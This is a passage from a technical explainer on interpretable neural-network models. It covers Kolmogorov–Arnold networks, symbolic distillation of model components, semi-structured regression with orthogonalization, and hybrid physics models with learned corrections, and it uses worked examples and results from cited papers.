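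The concepts can also add uncertainty. In a test on handwritten digits, the network learned its concepts from the images, and the researchers interpreted each one by looking at the images that produced its highest values. One seemed to represent diagonal strokes, mostly from sevens, but the meaning of its coefficient depends on whether that guess is right.

### Networks built from readable functions

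Another response is to replace max(0, z) with functions people know from school. Zhang, Kim and colleagues, in *Deep Learning and Symbolic Regression for Discovering Parametric Equations*, build on the equation-learner network, whose units apply operations such as sine, cosine and multiplication. A penalty during training pushes unimportant weights toward zero, and the program removes those below a threshold. If few enough weights remain, a person can write the network as an ordinary formula.

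Removing weights does more to make the formula readable than the choice of functions does. A unit that calculates the sine of a weighted sum of 50 inputs uses a familiar function, but its slope in t₁ is w₁ times the cosine of the whole sum. That slope can change sign when any of the other 49 inputs changes, so the unit is harder to interpret one input at a time than max(0, z), whose slope in t₁ never changes sign. Once only a few weights are left, the result is like any other short formula, and nesting makes it hard to read in the same way.

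In two of the designs, a second network sets the formula's coefficients from a separate quantity, such as position or time. These designs resemble a self-explaining network, except that the reader knows in advance which quantity the coefficients depend on. In a demonstration with images of moving springs, another network turned the pixels into a few numbers, and the formula related those numbers to one another. A reader still has to find out what the numbers measure.

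Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn the functions themselves. Each connection between two units has its own curve, which a person can plot, and each unit adds up the curves that lead into it. A single-layer network is therefore an additive model, but a second layer applies new curves to the sums, so inputs can interact. If the inner curves are ln(area) and ln(bathrooms) and the outer curve is the exponential, the output is area × bathrooms. An outer curve that rises and then falls can also reverse the direction of a term's effect.

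The name comes from a theorem that every continuous function on a box of inputs can take this form, with sums of curves inside other curves. These include functions that no one could follow, so the form alone can't make a function easy to understand.

In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) put such networks into a six-layer language model and plotted all 884,736 of their curves. Looking at each curve for one second would take more than ten days. They also checked whether the 50 most active curves in each layer closely matched one of six simple shapes, such as a straight line or a cubic. When the curves had little flexibility, 97% did. The figure fell to 18.7% with more flexible curves and 13.3% with the most flexible ones that trained properly, although these more flexible versions predicted text slightly worse. The simple shapes therefore resulted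 largely from the limit the researchers had set on flexibility. Alves and Vicente add that a formula can fit a curve well over the observed range without being the law behind it.

The curves have one advantage over the hidden units of an ordinary network. Each curve is an exact and separate part of the calculation, so a researcher who deletes one knows precisely what is gone. Deleting the least active 20 to 25% of the curves barely affected the predictions, though an ordinary network tolerated similar cuts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the structure more interpretable but says no one has convincingly demonstrated it at the scale of large language models.

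Readable curves can also fit the data without matching the parts that make up the function. Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a network on the function sin(x)/x and let it multiply curves together. It predicted accurately, but none of its active curves matched a short formula. This can happen because multiplying one curve by almost any function and dividing the other by the same function leaves their product unchanged. Bagrow and Bongard's own version selects from a list of formulas during training, with a penalty for each one it keeps. On this example, all of its active curves matched short formulas.

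They also compared how the two versions predicted the strength of concrete, which normally increases with age. They varied the age in 181 recipes while keeping the ingredients fixed. The standard network predicted that strength would fall by more than 1 megapascal, a unit of pressure, for 63.5% of the recipes, compared with 8.8% for their version. Yet the standard network was more accurate on new samples, with a typical error of 4.90 megapascals against 5.27. Age is easy to understand as an input, but neither that nor accurate predictions guaranteed that its effect had a sensible direction. In an additive model, all recipes would share one age curve, which an engineer could quickly check.

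The improvement may not be due to the formulas alone, because the two versions also differed in how their training measured errors and penalised complexity. Even the better version takes work to read. For one recipe, Bagrow and Bongard traced the predicted gain in strength from day 3 to day 365 through 32 hidden units. The most important unit accounted for 14.2 of the 24.7 megapascals, and its formula contained two waves. The waves happen to produce a steady rise over those ages but might not do so at later ages. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that even if every curve has a short formula, the formula for the whole network can be cumbersome.

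Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) make the same point more strongly in *Symbolic-KAN*, saying that a deep Kolmogorov–Arnold network, when written out, can be as opaque as an ordinary network. In their alternative, each unit ends up with one function from a list, applied to one weighted sum of the previous layer's values. In their tests, this often recovered the right functions. But a unit in an ordinary network also calculates a function of a weighted sum, so the chain rule applies exactly as before. The alternative is easier to follow because it has few units and uses familiar functions.

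Converting the curves into formulas after training also makes the parts depend on one another again. The usual program picks the best-fitting formula for each curve separately. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, point out that several formulas may fit a curve equally well but have different effects in the network. If the next curve is steep, it magnifies a small error. Their program instead tries each candidate formula in the network, briefly retrains the whole network and keeps the one that gives the smallest overall error. A version of this approach had the lowest typical error on seven of ten physics equations. In the best case, it reduced the error from 9.49 to 0.0212.

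This is partly why high scores for separate curves are weak evidence about the whole model. *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter* (2025) reports formulas with an R² above 0.99 at every active node of its network, but these scores don't show how well the formulas work together. *Can KAN CANs?* (2025), on the behaviour of elastic materials, found that the extracted formulas sometimes predicted worse than the network they came from. It attributes this partly to errors that build up from one fit to the next.

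### Replacing a component with a formula

Researchers can also leave the network's design unchanged and look for a formula that imitates one of its components, a method called symbolic distillation. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents software that records a component's inputs and outputs, runs symbolic regression on them, and replaces the component with the resulting formula.

They tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers. Each layer has a component that turns 1,536 numbers into 1,536 others. That is far too many for symbolic regression, so they compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to eight, and found one formula for each output. They did this in three layers and measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, so lower is better.

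| Version of the three components | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.62 |
| Compressed inputs and outputs | 13.73 |
| Compressed, with formulas | 13.76 |
| Components bypassed | 17.59 |

The formulas add only 0.03 more to the perplexity than compression alone, so they imitate the compressed components well. But compression had already done serious damage. Bypassing the three components adds 6.97 to the perplexity, and replacing them with formulas adds 3.14, so by this measure the version with formulas loses about 45% of what the components contribute. The test text was also of the same kind as the text the researchers had used to find the formulas.

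The 24 formulas explain little to a reader. Their variables are weighted sums of 1,536 numbers that, like column V17 in the house-price model, have no descriptive names. The results then pass through the later layers, so a formula's effect on the next word depends on everything else those layers receive. But Tan and colleagues wanted to make the model faster in this experiment, and it did process 8.3% more text per second.

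Their experiment with moving particles was more successful, for a reason that fits the algebra. One component of the network calculated a message for each pair of particles, and a second predicted each particle's acceleration from the sum of the messages arriving at it. Because forces also add up, the second component can predict correctly for both one neighbour and several only if its output for a sum of messages equals the sum of its outputs for the separate messages. It must therefore be linear in the messages, so the effect of one message does not depend on the others.

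So if a message has as many numbers as the force has directions, the messages equal the true forces, apart from a linear mixing of the directions. Symbolic regression found the right form of the law in all eight cases (two for each of four kinds of force) when each message had two numbers, but in only four when each had 100. Even the successful cases show that the components' roles were not uniquely determined. One formula for a spring mixed the horizontal and vertical directions, and the formulas for two of the forces omitted the receiving particle's mass. Tan and colleagues explain that the first component can calculate accelerations instead of forces, so that the second only has to add them up and pass on the sum, and the predictions are the same either way.

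A formula can also reproduce a network's answers without using the same quantities. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) tested this with two groups of data points. In one group, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1, and in the other they were both below 1, so either product could tell the groups apart. Symbolic regression on the data returned x₁x₂, but the output of a neural network trained on the same data depended on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Someone who took the first formula as an explanation of the network would wrongly conclude that x₃ and x₄ had no effect on its output.

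Wetzel's method found the second formula by searching for one whose slopes in the different inputs are in the same proportions as the network's. This comparison ignores any final stretching or squeezing of the output. He reports that in six other tests the method recovered the exact form of the rule four times and a good approximation twice. One of the rules was whether x₁² + 2x₂² exceeds 1. The network that learned it had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and so a million paths from each input, but it had learned something close to a short additive formula.

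A network can therefore have a simple description as a whole even if no one could find it by studying the units one at a time. Wetzel chose the rules for these tests himself, and they had at most six variables, so he could tell whether the formula was right. The components that Tan and colleagues replaced had 1,536 inputs and no known rule to compare the formulas with.

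## What happens to a term that is added to a neural network's output

A designer can also keep a term outside the network and add it at the end. A model of house prices might then be

predicted price = 30 × bathrooms + network(bathrooms, area, photographs)

The bathroom term looks the same as it does in a linear model, but the network also takes the number of bathrooms as an input. The term's visible coefficient is +30, but if the network's output falls by 50 for each extra bathroom, the predicted price falls by 20.

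Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, call models of this kind semi-structured. The general form is

prediction = Xβ + network

where X is a table with one row per case and one column per covariate, and β is the list of coefficients. Xβ is the readable part, an ordinary sum of terms. The network may take the same covariates, other data such as images, or both.

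Although a flexible network could learn the linear part too, Rügamer (2023) points out in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* that deep networks have trouble learning to pass an input on unchanged, so a separate linear part makes simple effects easier to learn. Medical researchers also want some parts of a model to be readable, with valid estimates of those parts' uncertainty.

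### Many coefficients, one prediction

Suppose the outcome is exactly 2x. A semi-structured model predicts it perfectly with a coefficient of 2 and a network that always outputs zero. It also does so with a coefficient of 0.3 and a network that outputs 1.7x, or with a coefficient of −5 and a network that outputs 7x. Training compares only the total prediction with the outcome, so no amount of data can distinguish these models.

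Rügamer calls the readable part identifiable if nobody can subtract a nonzero amount ξ from it, add ξ to the network's output, and get another version of the model that fits equally well. The example doesn't meet this condition, because moving ξ = 1.7x into the network changes the coefficient from 2 to 0.3. The definition covers only the readable part because a network's weights are hardly ever unique.

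It also concerns the total Xβ, not each coefficient in it. In the wage data, age always equalled education plus experience plus six, so different coefficients could give the same total. Fixing the division between the readable part and the network would not have determined those coefficients.

Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2021) show the problem in a small experiment in *deepregression*, a paper about software for these models. They generated 1,000 values of x and set y to 2x plus random noise. They trained a model with a linear term for x and a network that also took x as input. The linear term's coefficient was 0.907, so the network must have supplied most of the remaining 1.1. An ordinary linear regression on the same data gave 2.010.

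### Taking the linear part out of the network

The usual remedy is orthogonalization, which removes from the network's output everything that a linear function of the chosen covariates could express. With one covariate and no constant, the computer fits a line to the network's outputs u by least squares. The slope of this line is

a = (x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + …) / (x₁² + x₂² + …)

where the subscripts number the cases. If x is −1, 0 and 1 in three cases and the network outputs 1.7x, then a is (1.7 + 0 + 1.7) / 2 = 1.7. Subtracting 1.7x leaves nothing. If the network's output also contained a curve or an interaction, the part of it that no line could fit would remain.

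Rügamer, Kolb and Klein do this during training. At every step, they remove the linear part of the values in the network's last hidden layer, and the network adds only the remainder to the prediction. The network can then no longer supply 1.7x, so the coefficient has to account for the whole linear effect. They prove that this makes the readable part identifiable. In the deepregression experiment, it brought the coefficient to 2.002.

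Rügamer's 2023 paper moves the correction to the end:

1. Train the whole model without any restriction.
2. Calculate the network's output for every training case, and fit a linear function of the covariates to these outputs. Call its coefficients a.
3. Add a to β, and subtract Xa from the network's output.

The predictions stay the same because the model gains Xa in one place and loses it in the other:

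Xβ + u = X(β + a) + (u − Xa)

In the model with a coefficient of 0.3 and a network output of 1.7x, a is 1.7. The coefficient becomes 0.3 + 1.7 = 2 and the network's output becomes zero. At x = 10, the prediction is 20 both before the change (3 + 17) and after it (20 + 0).

In simulations with one, three or ten covariates, Rügamer set the true coefficients to evenly spaced values between −2.5 and 2.5. Without a correction, the typical error in a coefficient was usually above 1.5, about the average size of the coefficients. Both kinds of orthogonalization generally recovered the coefficients well, though the one applied during training sometimes had larger errors.

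The correction can change what a researcher concludes. Rügamer, Liew and colleagues (2024), in *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks*, predicted the turning forces at people's joints from movement sensors. Before the correction, the readable part showed no effect for a sensor on the lower leg, because the network had fitted nearly all of the linear relationship. After the correction, the readable part showed clear patterns. For example, higher readings early in the recording went with a lower sideways turning force at the hip during its first half.

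The damage can also be uneven within one model. When Rügamer analysed delays in a large collection of US flight records, the correction barely changed most of the effects. It made those of the scheduled departure and arrival times noticeably larger, though nobody could have told from the uncorrected model that these were the effects to distrust.

### Too many covariates and too few cases

Orthogonalization during training fails when there are more covariates than observations. With 200 covariates and 150 houses, a linear function can normally match any list of 150 numbers exactly. The network's entire output then counts as linear, so subtracting the linear part leaves nothing. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein regard this as a property of the method rather than a defect, because the readable part is identifiable in this case only if the network is excluded.

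A similar failure is possible even with data on a million houses. Training usually uses small batches of cases, often 32 at a time, and orthogonalizes each batch separately. If the house-price model has 200 covariates, a linear function can match the network's outputs in every batch, so the network never contributes anything.

Predictions also depend on which cases the computer processes together. With one covariate and a batch of one house, the line fits that house perfectly and removes the network's whole contribution. Rügamer shows that the extra squared error is inversely proportional to the batch size, so batches of 100 have about a tenth of the extra error of batches of 10. Turning off the orthogonalization when making predictions avoids the problem if the network has already learned to produce outputs without a linear part.

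Training is also slower with this restriction. In Rügamer's simulations, the number of extra training steps rose with the number of covariates. In theory, the restricted model can still express the same functions as an unrestricted one, as long as there are more observations than covariates.

The post-hoc version avoids most of these difficulties. It doesn't need batches, though for large datasets the computer can add up the necessary sums batch by batch and get exactly the same answer. With more covariates than observations, the method still preserves the predictions, but the coefficients are unreliable because infinitely many lists of coefficients match the network's outputs. The method picks the list with the smallest sum of squares. Rügamer acknowledges that his method doesn't solve this case.

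He also compared predictions on six public datasets. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better) with the larger of two sets of networks.

| Dataset | Additive model alone | Network alone | Both, orthogonalized during training | Both, orthogonalized afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 119 | 22 | 113 | 14 |
| Concrete | 7.1 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 140 | 63 | 120 | 57 |
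| Energy | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Forest fires | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Yacht | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

On the airfoil data, orthogonalization during training left the network with almost no influence, so the combined model predicted little better than the additive model alone. The last column shows how well the freely trained model predicts, because correcting it after training doesn't change its predictions. These results are good evidence that restricting a network during training can make predictions less accurate. They don't show whether the coefficients are right, because nobody knows the true effects in these datasets.

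### What the corrected coefficient measures

Adding a to β gives the same coefficients as fitting a linear function to the model's total predictions. The corrected coefficients are therefore the best linear summary of those predictions, including the network's contribution.

The coefficients from orthogonalization are also close to those from ordinary linear regression. If training has found the β that minimizes the squared errors, the errors have no linear relationship with the covariates, so fitting a linear function to the predictions gives the same coefficients as fitting it to the recorded outcomes. This explains why the deepregression experiment gave similar estimates, 2.002 with orthogonalization and 2.010 with plain regression. Someone who wants only the coefficients could skip the network. The combined model is useful because it also gives better predictions.

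A linear summary can differ a great deal from the effect of changing a covariate. Suppose that a model predicts x² and that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best linear summary, with a constant, is

x − 1/6

so the corrected coefficient is 1. But the true slope of x² is 2x, which runs from 0 to 2. Raising x from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the prediction, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17, while the coefficient suggests 0.1 both times. The network's remaining output, x² − x + 1/6, contains the difference. Orthogonalization guarantees that this remainder has no linear trend over the data as a whole, but it can still rise or fall steeply in places.

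Rügamer proposes measuring how much of the variation in the predictions each part accounts for. In this example, the linear part accounts for 94%, but its coefficient is twice the true slope at x = 0.25, and the true slope is zero at x = 0. A reader who sees only the percentage might think the coefficient describes the effect of x almost completely.

The summary also depends on the data. If x were spread between 0 and 2 instead, the same prediction formula would give a coefficient of 2. Unless x averages zero, the computer also has to remove the constant from the network's output along with the linear part. If it removes only the linear part, the coefficient in the x² example could be 0.75 or 1, depending on whether the readable part's constant is 0 or −1/6. The deepregression software leaves the constant out of the orthogonalization by default.

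Replacing the linear term with a curve would solve the problem with x². Orthogonalization would then move all of x² into the curve, and the curve's graph would show the slope rising from 0 to 2. Rügamer extends the method to such curves. He warns that if training penalized jagged curves, the orthogonalization has to include the same penalty, or it removes too much from the network.

A curve doesn't capture interactions, which stay in the network. If the combined model predicts prices by the earlier formula with the term 0.5 × area × bathrooms, and area and bathrooms are unrelated in the data, the corrected coefficient for bathrooms is only the average effect in that sample, so it could still mislead a seller with a studio flat.

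### When the corrected sign is wrong

The correction can even reverse the direction of an effect when the network has inputs that the readable part lacks. Claes, Huynh-Thu and Geurts (2023), in *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression and dynamical systems*, created data from

y = −0.5x₀ + x₁ + noise

in which x₁ rises by 1.125 on average when x₀ rises by one. Their readable part contained only x₀, so the right coefficient was −0.5. But a linear regression on x₀ alone gives −0.5 + 1.125 = 0.625, because x₀ also stands in for x₁. Orthogonalizing an accurate model of y with respect to x₀ gives the same 0.625. It makes the coefficient unique, but as a description of what happens when x₀ changes alone, the sign is wrong.

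Claes and colleagues compared several ways of training the two parts, using 50 training cases. When they fitted x₀'s coefficient first and trained the network on what remained, the coefficient was off by 224% on average, as the wrong answer of 0.625 implies. With their own method, it was off by 26% on average. Both methods had an average squared prediction error of 0.30, so checking ordinary predictions would not have revealed the mistake.

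Their method uses partial dependence, the average prediction of a model when one input is set to a chosen value. They first train a network on all the inputs. Then they set x₀ to one value in every training case, leave x₁ as it was, and average the predictions. They repeat this for other values of x₀ and fit the coefficient to the averages. Since every average uses the same values of x₁, the correlation between x₀ and x₁ no longer affects the result.

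The method relies on the network predicting accurately for combinations that may be rare, such as a tiny flat with four bathrooms. It did badly with only 30 training cases, when the first network was poor. It also doesn't fix the problem with x², because it still fits one slope to averages that follow a curve.

A good coefficient may also help with predictions for unusual cases. Claes and colleagues added one linear term to a network that predicted a power plant's output. On ordinary test cases, every version had an error of 0.07. They then trained the models without the quarter of cases with the lowest output and tested them on that quarter. The error stayed at 0.07 for the combined model trained with partial dependence. It rose to 0.23 or 0.24 when the combined model was trained in two other ways, and to 0.36 for the network alone.

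### Restricting what goes into the network

A simpler precaution is to remove x₀ from the network's inputs. The network then can't supply or cancel a linear effect of x₀ unless its other inputs carry information about x₀. In the same simulation, one training method alternated between updating the coefficient and updating the network. Removing x₀ from the network's inputs cut that method's error in the coefficient from 187% to 16% and barely changed its predictions.

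This works only if the readable term captures the whole effect of x₀ on the outcome. In another simulation, the outcome contained both 0.2x₀² and sin(1.5x₀), but the readable part included only the squared term. Removing x₀ from the network raised the prediction error from 0.35 to 0.56, because nothing left in the model could represent the sine.

Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, object to a further assumption in designs with separate inputs. If one part takes travel time and the other takes income, a sum of the two can't represent the fact that richer travellers might pay more to save a minute. Their own model, TasteNet, uses the network to set the coefficient. For a choice between two routes, the score of each route might be

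score = constant − cost + b(income, job, schedule) × time

where the network calculates b from the traveller's characteristics. The model converts the difference between the scores into a probability, much as logistic regression does.

The network never takes travel time as an input, so b is the exact effect of one more minute on a route's score for that traveller, whether the trip takes ten minutes or an hour. If b is −0.5 and cost is in dollars, saving a minute is worth 50 cents to the traveller. A self-explaining network gives a weaker guarantee because its coefficients can change with the covariates they multiply. Han and colleagues also pass b through a function that can't return a positive number, so a longer journey never raises a route's score.

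TasteNet was tested on 14,000 simulated choices with known values of time. Its estimates for new travellers were off by 1.6% on average. A model with the correct formula was off by 1.5%, and two models that left out some interactions were off by 10% and 14%. This was a favourable test because the simulated data had exactly the form TasteNet assumes, with a straight-line effect of time for each person. The effect of income is still hard to read because it runs through the network, but a reader can plot b against income for each kind of traveller.

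Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, let every covariate have a coefficient and still interact with the others. After rescaling the covariates so that each averages zero and has a standard deviation of one, they use

prediction = β₀ + β₁x₁(1 + g₁) + β₂x₂(1 + g₂) + …

Each g is the output of a network that takes all the covariates except the one g multiplies, and g is zero when those covariates are at their averages. If every covariate except x₁ is at its average, the formula reduces to β₀ + β₁x₁. The coefficient β₁ is therefore the effect of raising x₁ by one standard deviation in an otherwise average case. β₁ is identifiable because two predictions are enough to calculate it.

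But the coefficient describes only those cases. Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the formula

3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)) − 3x₂(1 + sin(−2x₁))

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1. The coefficient of x₁ is 3, and this is its exact effect when x₂ is 0. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, however, the slope in x₁ is about 12. When x₂ is −1, it is about −6.

The adjusted coefficient for an individual case, β₁(1 + g₁), doesn't give these slopes either. It is about 6 when x₂ is 1 and about 0 when x₂ is −1. It leaves out the second term of the formula, in which x₁ changes the multiplier of x₂. So a patient can't use the individual coefficients to work out what would happen if one measurement changed.

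The coefficient also needn't be an average effect. In β₁x₁(1 + x₂²), β₁ is half the average slope, because x₂² averages one after the rescaling. With 50 covariates, hardly any case is close to average in the other 49, so the coefficient may describe a case that isn't in the data.

The model recovered the true coefficients in simulated regressions with 200 training cases, where the data again had the form it assumes. With 50 covariates, its squared prediction error was 0.33, compared with about 13 for both a linear model and an ordinary network. The model can't represent an effect such as x₁², because g₁ doesn't take x₁ as an input. Xu and colleagues suggest adding x₁² as a new covariate, but that covariate can't change separately from x₁.

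### Physical equations with a learned correction

Scientists use the same kind of sum when they know only part of an equation. They might know how gravity pulls on a pendulum but have no formula for the friction that slows it. They can write the known part as an equation with an unknown number, such as the pendulum's natural frequency, and train a network to fit the rest. If the network is too flexible, it can correct for almost any value of the frequency.

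*Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) introduced the APHYNITY method for this problem and reported better forecasts and parameter estimates than earlier approaches on three kinds of physical system. *Deep learning for spatio-temporal forecasting* (2022) explains that, in this method, the physical part should account for as much of the data as possible and the network only for what remains. Training therefore penalizes the size of the network's output.

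When the physical part is a linear term, making the network's output as small as possible is the same as fitting the term by least squares, so it gives the same answer as orthogonalization and has the same weakness. For example, suppose a spring's force is αv − βv³, where v is its displacement. If v is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the least-squares line for v³ is 0.6v. A scientist who knows only the αv term and keeps the network's output as small as possible will therefore get α − 0.6β instead of α.

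Takeishi (2026) tested this kind of spring in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*. The typical error in α was 0.187 with a penalty on the network's output and 0.013 with Takeishi's method, although the two versions predicted the motion almost equally well. The overlap between v and v³ probably explains much of the difference in error.

Takeishi's method looks for a network that still predicts well after small changes to its weights. It assumes that a wrong physical parameter makes the network's task harder, so the weights must be more finely tuned to make up for it. At each training step, the computer shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that increases the error fastest, calculates from there how to improve the model, and then returns to the original weights to apply that change. This first shift leaves out the physical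 parameters, because the data should determine a good estimate of them precisely.

The next table compares this method with unrestricted training and with training that penalizes the size of the network's change to the physical model's result. The wind tunnel data are real measurements, and the parameter errors for them are differences from a value that earlier researchers suggested.

| | No restriction | Penalty on the network | Takeishi's method |
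|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, error in parameter | 0.0199 | 0.0004 | 0.0037 |
| Pendulum, error in prediction | 0.091 | 0.431 | 0.082 |
| Wind tunnel, error in parameter | 0.696 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| Wind tunnel, error in prediction | 53.1 | 52.8 | 50.9 |

In the wind tunnel, the unrestricted model predicted only about 4% worse than Takeishi's, but the error in its parameter was more than 30 times as large. For the pendulum, the penalty gave the best parameter and by far the worst predictions. Takeishi suggests that users who need better predictions could hold the physical parameter constant and retrain the network.

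None of these methods is guaranteed to find the correct parameter. Takeishi acknowledges this and adds that what counts as correct depends on beliefs about how the data arose. A preference for small or simple networks helps only if the missing physics is small or simple.

More varied data can help when the existing data are too weak to determine a parameter. In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) studied an oscillator with two changing quantities, using a known equation for one and a small neural network for the other. They wrote the network out as part of the equations so they could calculate a confidence interval, or range of plausible values, for each of its weights as well as for the physical parameters.

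The model fitted data from one experiment well, but the widest interval was 881% of the size of its parameter. Using the same number of measurements from two experiments with different starting positions reduced the maximum to 278%. Removing parameters that were both small and uncertain, then refitting the others, reduced it to 84%. Part of this last improvement is automatic, because removing the most uncertain parameters lowers the maximum even if the remaining intervals stay the same.

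Varied experiments help in this case because different starting positions provide data on parts of the motion where the network would otherwise have to extrapolate. They would not help with the model that predicts 2x, because a term of 0.3x and a network output of 1.7x add up to the right answer for every x.
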